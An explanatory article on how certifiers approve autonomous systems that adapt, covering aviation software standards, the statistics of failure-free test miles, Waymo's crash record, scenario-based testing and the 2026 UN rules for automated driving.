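# Certifying autonomous systems that must adapt to environments they were not tested in

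## What certification asks for and why adaptation strains it

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Airliners and many medical devices must be certified before they enter service, and the practice developed around products that do not change after they are built. It suits autonomous systems less well. These are machines that carry out a task without a person directing each step, and engineers want many of them to adapt, or change how they respond based on what they encounter in use. A flight controller might compensate for a damaged wing, or a robot might improve its grip on kinds of objects it was not trained on. Designers add adaptation because they cannot list in advance the conditions a system will encounter, but the certifier has to decide before those conditions occur.

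### What a certificate is

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard on conformity assessment (checking things against requirements), provides the common vocabulary. It defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", according to *What is certification?* (2021) from the IAF, a now-closed international forum on accreditation. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has shown that specified requirements are met (Gaia-X, *Attestation*, glossary entry). The third party is independent of both the maker and the user. It can be a state regulator or a private firm (European Union Agency for Railways, *Certification body*). The statement gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

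A test result establishes less than a certificate does. It records what one article did on one occasion under documented conditions. BSI, the British standards body, lists testing and certification as separate functions of conformity assessment. To get from one to the other, someone must judge that the results, with any accompanying analysis, support a claim about future use. A permit to experiment involves no such claim. It lets a developer operate an unproven system to collect the missing evidence, usually with restrictions on where and under whose supervision. The permit shows that the authority finds the trial tolerable, not that the system meets its requirements.

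In the ISO wording, "demonstrated" is broad enough that a mathematical proof or a laboratory test can satisfy it. In a stricter sense, demonstration means evidence from running the system in the environment where people will use it. Much of the difficulty with adaptive systems is deciding how far a certifier can do without this stricter kind of evidence.

The "stated use" must also be defined. For an autonomous system, the developer does this by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as roads, weather, speeds or sensor quality. A shuttle bus might be limited to mapped city streets in daylight, without snow, at speeds below 30 km/h. A certificate for that use would give no assurance about the same bus on a motorway at night.

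### How conventional software earns approval

Civil aviation has a fully developed version of the conventional method. The main text is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011; its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. DO-178C is not law. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one means of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules and allows others (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The guidance sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met.

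Work begins with a safety assessment of the aircraft system, which determines how severe the consequences would be if a given function failed. That severity sets one of five software levels, from A down to E. Level A is for "catastrophic" failures, which Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* says could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the level then determines how rigorous development and testing must be. At Level D, for example, the source code is not part of the approved design data.

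The other pillar is traceability, which means that every requirement links to code and to a passed test, and every piece of code links back to a requirement. This exposes code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a requirement for a fuel gauge states that a warning must appear within two seconds of the usable fuel falling below 500 kg. A programmer writes code for it. A tester then writes tests from the requirement, not the code, covering fuel quantities just above and just below the threshold and a dead sensor. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* traces these two-way links, and testing against requirements, to the previous edition, DO-178B. Engineers use analysis where tests would be inconclusive or too expensive.

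Certification rests on the assumption that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, as Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) state in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies a related assumption, that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Both seem reasonable for code that a person wrote line by line and that does not change afterwards.

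### Four senses of "predictable"

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA researchers for the FAA, holds that what matters is whether anyone can understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation. The study considered determinism, which people often use to sum up these demands, and dropped it as a requirement. Every physical system has some randomness, if only from electrical noise in its sensors. Ordinary programs that run several threads at once can also take a different internal path each time, which need not matter if the designer has handled the interactions and the whole calculation finishes before its deadline. An adaptive system may be deterministic or not.

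"Predict" still needs unpacking, because at least four different things go by that name.

- Behaviour is repeatable if the same input, from the same starting state, gives the same output. A pocket calculator returns 56 for 7 × 8 every time.
- It is traceable if an engineer can connect it to a requirement. A lift stays put while its doors are open because a written rule forbids movement, and the engineer can point to the interlock that enforces the rule.
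- It is bounded if it stays within known limits, even though nobody can name the exact output beforehand. A lorry with a working limiter may be doing 60 or 85 km/h under engine power, but not 120.
- It is statistically known if the single case is uncertain and the frequency is not. A manufacturer cannot tell which light bulb will fail this year but may know that about two in a hundred will.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a robot mower with a randomised controller turns through a random angle whenever it reaches the wire around the lawn. Its path differs each time it mows, so it is not repeatable in any useful way. But it is bounded if the wire and its sensor work, which is mainly what matters to a neighbour with a flower bed.

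Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel-measurement system for which the conventional design uses a large lookup table to convert sensor signals into a fuel quantity, because the tank shapes and sensor quirks are too irregular for a simple formula. Two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, replaced the table with a neural network, a mathematical function whose many numerical weights are set by training on examples. They generated the examples from the same detailed model of the fuel system that would have filled the table. They adjusted the weights until the error was within tolerance, checked the network against separate data, and then froze it. The result is a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change after approval unless somebody approves a new version.

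The network is now repeatable, since identical sensor readings give an identical fuel figure. It is not traceable in the ordinary way, because no engineer can match an individual weight to a requirement. Engineers can link the network to its requirements only by showing that it behaves as specified as a whole. Repeatability gives little assurance of this, because the network can give the same wrong answer every time for a reading between two test points. The developers therefore added a mathematical bound showing that the output stayed well behaved between those points, which did more than repeatability to make the design defensible.

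The statistical sense can avoid these problems when the claims are modest. But demonstrating a very low failure rate requires more failure-free operation than any practical test programme can provide.

### Four things called adaptation

"Adaptive", like "predictable", is used loosely. In its mildest sense, it describes a fixed system that tolerates variation. Engineers can give a controller wide safety margins, or they can use gain scheduling, in which they work out several sets of controller settings in advance, for different speeds for instance, and the aircraft looks up the right set as it flies. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, counted gain scheduling as a partial form of adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count it as adaptive, since every setting comes from a table that engineers have already analysed, and they can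 verify it with the standard DO-178 methods. Their usage is more helpful to a certifier. These fixed systems remain repeatable and traceable, but a failure rate measured in one mix of conditions may not hold in another, and their bounds are only as reliable as the designers' assumptions about the aircraft and its surroundings.

A controller that retunes itself changes its own gains, the multipliers that set how strongly it corrects an error. In one common design, it repeatedly compares the aircraft's actual response to a command with the response that a reference model calculates as ideal, and uses the difference to adjust the gains. This makes the controller less repeatable, since the same stick movement can produce a different response after an hour of turbulence. An engineer can predict its performance only by knowing its learning history. Its performance is also harder to bound. A controller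 that adapts quickly may swing badly while it adjusts, one that adapts slowly may not settle in time, and either may start fitting itself to sensor noise. Traceability is affected least, because somebody wrote the rule for changing the gains and each gain has an engineering meaning.

Some models continue to learn in service. The retuning controller strictly belongs in this category too, since online learning covers any system that changes its own parameters while operating, but it changes only a handful of gains, rather than thousands of weights that have no individual meaning. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, from "learning" AI, which adapts in the operational environment, and it wants distinct assurance methods for each. Its worry, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is that a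 learning system may adapt in a way that degrades performance and weakens its original safety profile. Learning in service affects all four senses of predictability. The loss of statistical predictability is easy to overlook because last year's safety record may be good, but the model has changed since then.

The last kind is the product that its maker updates between releases. Each release is a fixed system and can be as repeatable as any other, but it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. This puts the statistical record at risk and obliges the developer to re-establish traceability. Conventional practice addresses the problem with a change impact analysis. Under the FAA's guidance, a developer who modifies approved software works out how far the changes extend, what they affect and what needs verifying again. With handwritten code, the trace links help the developer contain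 the change. Retraining a neural network may change every weight at once, which makes it hard to identify any part that was unaffected. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that researchers are still developing methods for assessing such changes, while the American and European aviation regulators work on their guidance.

### The dilemma

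Write a system's output as *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* stands for the conditions it meets and *θ* for its internal parameters. Testers run the system with its parameters at *θ*₀, in a set of known conditions *X*₀, and find that it meets its requirements. But the certificate has to cover *f*(*x*, *θ*) for every *x* in the conditions of use, *X*₁, which are unknown at the time of testing, and for every *θ* that the system could reach if its parameters change from *θ*₀.

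With a frozen model, only the step from *X*₀ to *X*₁ remains. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and those met in use. It can occur inside the operational design domain, for example when the declared domain includes rain but all the test days had drizzle. It can cause trouble even when the system does not learn. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris, which its developers checked against 20 requirements in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

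Learning adds the step from *θ*₀ to all the other values, and the two steps are not independent. The parameters change in response to the conditions, so unfamiliar surroundings can move the system away from the tested version just when the test conditions no longer apply. A certifier therefore cannot assess the two steps separately.

Wilkinson and colleagues explain why more testing is not enough. The parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Testers also have no reference for the correct output, because it depends on an internal state that has evolved through learning and that nobody can observe. It would help to have a way of sorting the learned states into a manageable number of classes, so that one test could stand for many, and a measure of how much of the learned state space a set of tests had covered. Neither existed in 2016. The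 researchers concluded that certification based mainly on testing was unlikely to work, that it would have to rely more on mathematical analysis, and that the existing regulatory framework could accommodate this without major change.

That last conclusion is more of a plan than a result. It came from work on a notional flight controller, chosen partly because it was easy to model, and the team acknowledged that some of the necessary analysis tools were not yet available. *Technical Discipline*, the FAA's page on machine learning, states that assuring such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance. Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

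Where a checklist is inadequate, one alternative is to review an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, observed that standards like DO-178B work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but seem likely to work less well where innovation moves faster than that experience accumulates. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend starting with a safety case. The argument still needs support, however, and where demonstration is missing, three substitutes recur.

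Scenario-based testing puts the system through a structured set of described situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, instead of waiting for them to occur in ordinary use. Testers can produce rare events on demand, but only those that someone thought to describe.

Bounded adaptation lets the system change only within limits that its developers set and justified before approval. Even a small range contains infinitely many settings, so the justification must be an argument that covers the whole range rather than a set of tests of individual settings.

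Runtime monitoring adds a component that checks during operation whether the system or its surroundings have gone outside approved limits. In some designs, a simpler, certified controller then takes over. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, thought engineers "(sort of)" knew how to certify this arrangement. Monitoring helps only if it detects the problem in time and the system still has a safe response available.

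## Self-driving cars and the number of miles a safety claim needs

The most direct way to show that a system is safe is to run it where people will use it and count the failures. Self-driving cars are a good test of this approach because they operate on public streets, their operators have to report crashes, and their failure rate can be compared with that of human drivers. The number of miles needed to support a safety claim depends mostly on how rare the failure is, and for road deaths it is very large.

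### Failure-free miles

Suppose a car has a fixed probability *r* of a fatal failure in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a true rate of *r* or worse. If the rate were that bad, a clean run of *n* miles would have a probability of at most e^(−*rn*). To reach a confidence level *C*, the tester keeps driving until this probability has fallen to 1 − *C*. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C* for *n* gives

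*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs to drive about three times the average distance between failures at the target rate. Here, 95% confidence means that a car no better than the target would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that the car is safe with 95% probability.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads, where the death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

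This is the best case, since nobody dies. If one death occurs, the tester must use the probability of at most one death, which is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), where *m* = *rn* is the average number of deaths at the human rate. This probability falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, or at about 435 million miles. The death adds seven years to the hundred-car test, though it is no sign that the car is worse than a human driver, because human drivers would average almost five deaths over the same distance.

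Both figures support only the claim that the car's death rate is lower than the human rate. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating safety could require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence before the cars went on sale.

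### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers had run into the same problem more than two decades earlier, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered systems whose permitted probability of failure was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Under the rule, a target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand. The software can't be changed during that time.

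Butler and Finelli examined two ways to avoid so much testing. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict the time to the next failure from how the gaps between failures lengthen as engineers fix faults. They found that these models still need excessive amounts of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that if one fails, another can still work. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But different teams' versions may fail on the same difficult inputs. If just 1% of the failures coincide, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, and ruling out that 1% takes as much testing as the extra versions were meant to avoid.

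Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how little evidence a failure-free record provides to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If all rates are initially equally plausible, a program that has run for *t* hours without failure has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) probability of surviving another *s* hours. It therefore has only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 10,000 failure-free hours, it has a 91% chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only a 1-in-11 chance of surviving the next 100,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that targets of this size had prompted the earlier paper.

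### What prior evidence can contribute

Engineers usually have some opinion about a car's safety before a test begins, because they have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps operated an earlier version for years. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

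Prior evidence reduces the number of test miles a developer needs. Suppose that evidence is equivalent to *b* failure-free miles (formally, an exponential prior distribution for the failure rate, with mean 1/*b*). After *n* more failure-free miles, the probability that the true rate is worse than *r* is e^(−*r*(*b* + *n*)). For a 95% probability of beating the human death rate, *b* and *n* must total 275 million. A developer whose prior evidence is equivalent to 250 million failure-free miles therefore needs only 25 million more on the road.

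This saving is legitimate, but somebody has to justify the 250 million. Most of the evidence that could support it comes from an earlier release, another city or a simulated street. A certifier needs a reason to think each kind of evidence is relevant and a way to convert it into road miles, such as how many road miles a million simulated miles should count as. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, simulated miles provide no evidence about that hazard.

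The stricter the target, the more the safety claim depends on the prior. Ten flight computers running for a year without failure would supply about 88,000 of the 3 billion hours needed, and the prior would have to supply the other 99.997%. The certifier would in effect be approving the prior, because the test would barely change the answer. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood judged that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

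### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Most of those miles came from running a commercial service, so Waymo gathered most of the evidence after its cars had started carrying the public.

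The comparison needs care because companies and human drivers report different things. A federal order requires operators of automated vehicles to report even minor contact, whereas most human crash data come from the police, who never hear about many collisions. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It uses human crash and mileage data from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police.

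| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reductions are Waymo's, and the counts are derived from its published figures. The intervals are Poisson calculations from those counts and treat the human rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger, especially in the first row. That row relies on a correction for unreported injuries, which Waymo acknowledges has no straightforward confidence interval and may differ from city to city.

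Waymo's researchers published earlier results from this method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles and, in 2025, over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The figures to June 2026 come from the company's own update.

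Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the crash narratives and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to Smart Cities Dive. The estimate is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so its uncertainty interval is roughly 60% to 76%. Teoh and colleagues also found that the cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

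The two analyses agree closely on injuries, where the IIHS figure was 81%. They agree less on San Francisco, where the IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes (Carrier Management, 2026) and Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Neither figure refutes the other, because the analyses cover different periods, measure different outcomes and account differently for where in the city the cars drive. Any claim about Waymo's safety record in San Francisco should therefore specify which analysis it uses. Both analyses rely on mileage data from Waymo, the only company that published enough for the IIHS to calculate a rate.

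The record supports a much weaker claim about deaths. Waymo publishes no separate death rate, saying that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The national rate is also only a rough guide because it includes freeways and rural roads. The three crashes in the last row of the table include any fatal crashes that met Waymo's criteria, except those for which it could not obtain a police report. If deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries, Waymo's cars prevent most of them. That seems plausible, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to establish it.

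### When the conditions or the car change

All these calculations assume a fixed system and a stable mix of conditions. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the mix. Suppose that a car's risk of a fatal failure is 10⁻⁸ per mile in familiar conditions and 10⁻⁶ in novel ones, and that 1% of its miles are novel. Its total risk per mile is

0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁸

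Now the operator expands, and the novel share rises to 10%:

0.90 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10.9 × 10⁻⁸

The risk has gone up about 5.5 times, although the car has not changed. The earlier record would have given little warning. Showing a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile takes about 150 million miles without a failure, of which only 1.5 million would be in novel conditions. A car with this novel-condition risk would have a 22% chance of covering those 1.5 million miles without a failure.

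Adaptation makes this harder because the two risks are no longer constant. A car that learned from unfamiliar streets might lower the 10⁻⁶ risk, or it might learn a habit that raised the 10⁻⁸ risk, and nobody could tell which from the miles it drove before it adapted.

For Waymo's cars, this problem comes mostly from software updates. The company evaluates each new software configuration before release, but its published rates pool the miles from all of them. Waymo argues that dividing the data would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Both points are fair, but the pooled rate averages over past versions, so a new release could be worse than that average for a long time before it showed. Across its four older markets, the fleet averaged about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one release would have to stay unchanged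 for about eighteen months to log 275 million miles, but federal crash reports from the eleven months to April 2026 list three software versions.

### Opening in a new city

Insurers have to quantify this problem because they must set a price before self-driving cars have any record in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, built a Bayesian model that treats each city's crash rate as a blend of a common average, local features such as the density of intersections, and the effect of the software version. The model estimates a new city's rate using data from existing cities, with more weight on similar ones. A neural network learned the measure of similarity from road maps, census data and human crash records.

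Jang fitted the model to 648 Waymo crashes, most of them presumably minor because the federal reports include slight contact. The raw rates ran from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, but some of that spread probably comes from how Jang estimated mileage. Waymo had not published mileage for the exact period, so Jang divided the total among the cities by their share of all driving to the end of 2025. This method gave Austin, a newer market, 7.3 million miles over eleven months. Judging by Waymo's later totals, the cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone, so Austin's true rate may be little more than half the raw figure.

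The forecasts for cities with no record were as follows.

| City | Most similar existing city | Median forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |

For Miami, the top of the interval is about 250 times the bottom, so 116 million miles driven elsewhere provide very little information about it. Oddly, all three medians are far below the lowest rate in any existing city, apparently because the forecasts leave out the effect of the software version responsible for most of the crashes. When Jang predicted each existing city from the others, the similarity scale did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage, if there is one.

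Local miles narrow the range fairly quickly for common crashes. In Jang's calculation, a first million miles in Boston would move the median to 0.55 if there were no crashes and to 2.19 if there were three. But small samples can mislead in either direction. According to Collision Repair Mag, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on about 555,000 miles. At the average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would have changed the conclusion.

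Operators therefore open their services in stages. Waymo first runs its cars with a specialist on board, then without one but only for employees, and then for members of the public. In Houston and Dallas, it admitted riders from an interest list in February 2026 and everyone in August. It adds freeways later, after a separate round of driverless testing. Each stage can expose frequent problems. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that the cars do better than human drivers, but would provide almost no information about deaths.

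For that reason, Waymo cannot base the decision to open in a new area on local mileage, and it does not claim to. It says that it uses its safety framework and its safety case, an assurance case supported by scenario tests and other evidence, to decide whether a configuration is safe enough. It then uses crash statistics to check those judgements afterwards. It also argues that a good record builds confidence that the same process will work in new areas. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on Waymo having considered whatever is new about the area.

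In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless trips for employees in Denver. Denver gets regular snow, unlike the five cities behind Waymo's statistics, which get almost none. Jang's model, which gave Denver the narrowest interval of the three, has terms for rain and fog but none for snow.

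## Approving automated cars by testing scenarios

A developer can test how its cars handle snow without waiting for it to fall where they operate. It can drive a car on a frozen test track, or run the software through a simulated slippery junction a thousand times. Scenario-based testing does this systematically, using a catalogue of situations. It helps make up for a shortage of miles driven on real roads, but only if the catalogue includes the situations that will cause harm.

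### From a description to a verdict

The developer first declares the car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to drive in. This determines which scenarios the catalogue includes. For example, a car meant only for motorways needs scenarios with roadworks but not zebra crossings.

Engineers describe each situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a slower car cuts in from the next lane". A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges, perhaps 20–60 km/h for the automated car's speed and 2–40 m for the gap. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run as a test, fixes every value. For example, the automated car is doing 60 km/h, the other car is doing 40 km/h, and the gap is 10 m.

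The ranges come from recorded traffic, crash reports and expert judgement. Testers can sample values from them at random, in proportion to how often each value occurs in real traffic. This gives an estimate of how often the car would fail in that scenario, but most of the runs test easy cases. Alternatively, a search algorithm can use each result to choose a harder case for the next run. This finds failures quickly, but the share of runs that fail cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on the road.

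Most runs take place in simulation, which is cheap and harms nobody. Testers carry out a smaller selection on a test track, with a real car and dummy pedestrians. They then take the car onto public roads to check how it behaves in ordinary traffic and whether the simulated traffic was realistic.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, has an unusually exact rule for the cut-in. If the other car was visible for long enough beforehand, the system must avoid a collision whenever

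TTC > *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

*v* is the closing speed, and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by *v* as the other car enters the lane. The rule allows 0.35 seconds to react, and the other term is the distance needed to lose the speed difference at 6 m/s², divided by *v*. In the example above, *v* is 5.6 m/s, so the threshold is 0.81 seconds. A crash would count as a failure if the gap were 10 m, which gives a time to collision of 1.8 seconds, but would be allowed if the gap were 4 m, which gives 0.72 seconds.

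The regulation's guidance also includes a model of a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Testers can simulate this driver in the same scenarios and check whether the automated car does at least as well.

### How much a set of tests covers

If a logical scenario has ten parameters and testers choose five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each in real time, running them all would take one computer about nine years, or a thousand computers three and a half days. Testing every combination is therefore feasible for this one logical scenario. With fifteen parameters, a thousand computers would need 29 years.

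Pairwise testing, a popular shortcut, requires only that every value of each parameter appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests, but it leaves most combinations of three or more values untested. The same ten parameters have 15,000 three-way combinations of values. A set of 40 tests can cover at most 4,800 of them, or 32%, and at most about 6% of the four-way combinations. If a car fails only when low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in grey clothing occur together, a pairwise set will probably miss the failure. It also misses failures that occur between the chosen values or depend on the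 order of events. No method of combining parameters can include a parameter that nobody listed.

Coverage also does not measure risk, because a car that passes 99% of the scenarios in a catalogue may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how often the remaining 1% occur in traffic. The developer can account for this by weighting each scenario's failure rate by its frequency, as in the earlier sum for familiar and novel miles. But that sum leaves out crashes in situations missing from the catalogue.

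### Whether simulated results hold up

A simulator can misrepresent the car, its surroundings or what its sensors would detect. Sensors are particularly difficult to simulate, and many simulations skip them to save computing time, instead giving the driving software a ready-made list of objects with their exact positions. Such a test can show that the software brakes for a pedestrian on the list, but not that the car would have detected her.

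Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated results with those of a real automated car on a test track in California, using scenarios in which a pedestrian crossed the car's path. Roughly six in ten of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to try on the track. It was much weaker as a substitute for track testing, because even a few false passes in a hundred is far higher than the failure rates that matter for road deaths. The comparison was also small, and it was done on a test track rather than public streets.

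Developers publish little that would let outsiders compare their simulators' predictions with later results on the road. Approval authorities therefore ask for evidence that a simulator is credible, such as runs of the same scenario in simulation and on a track. These comparisons give reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but less reason to trust it in the rare cases where testers need it most.

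### The European and United Nations rules

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021. It originally allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on motorways, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. A human driver must be ready to take over when the system signals.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, covers fully automated vehicles, including driverless shuttles and robotaxis in a defined area. It lists traffic scenarios that the manufacturer must consider, along with any others relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. Authorities also audit how the company manages safety, assess the credibility of its simulations, run their own tests and receive reports once the vehicles are in service. The regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a guide to acceptable risk. Confirming that figure would take about 30 million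 hours without a death, by the arithmetic used earlier for test miles, so it can serve as a target in a safety case but no trial before approval could establish it.

The newest rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body. On 24 June 2026 it voted for two texts with the same technical requirements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose 62 parties recognise one another's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China but provides no mutual recognition. Countries still have to write this second text into their own law. No country voted against it, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a compilation of the forum's session reports.

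The June vote did not bring the UN Regulation into force either. In a formal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months. That period ends in late January 2027, so no manufacturer can obtain an approval under the Regulation in 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which does not match the notice.

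The requirements cover the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The company must run an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk from design to retirement. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the company must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case showing that the system can handle the whole driving task. It must also monitor the vehicles in service and report what it finds. The vehicles themselves must record safety-relevant data.

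Automated vehicles must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules do not reduce this standard to a single score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts the safety-case approach with a "bright-line performance metric". Japan's co-chair of the drafting group also explained, in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts rely more on safety management and related evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the scenario results and other evidence make a good enough argument for safety.

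Deciding what belongs in the catalogue of scenarios also takes judgement. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether this would require a car to respond to insects. The group postponed the question.

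### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, where the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to harm.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has examined the situation, and the car copes | The developer knows that the car can fail, and must improve it or restrict its use |
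| Unknown | Nobody has examined the situation, but the car would cope | Nobody has examined the situation, and the car would fail |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They look for unknown ones through random simulation, long road trials and reports from cars in service. They aim to make both groups small enough to accept, since nobody can show that every unsafe scenario has been found.

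Developers can use statistics to estimate roughly how likely the next incident is to be of a type they have not seen before. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 logged incidents into types and finds 60 types that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 60/10,000, or 0.6%. This estimate holds only while the car and its surroundings stay the same, and it does not measure how serious the new type will be.

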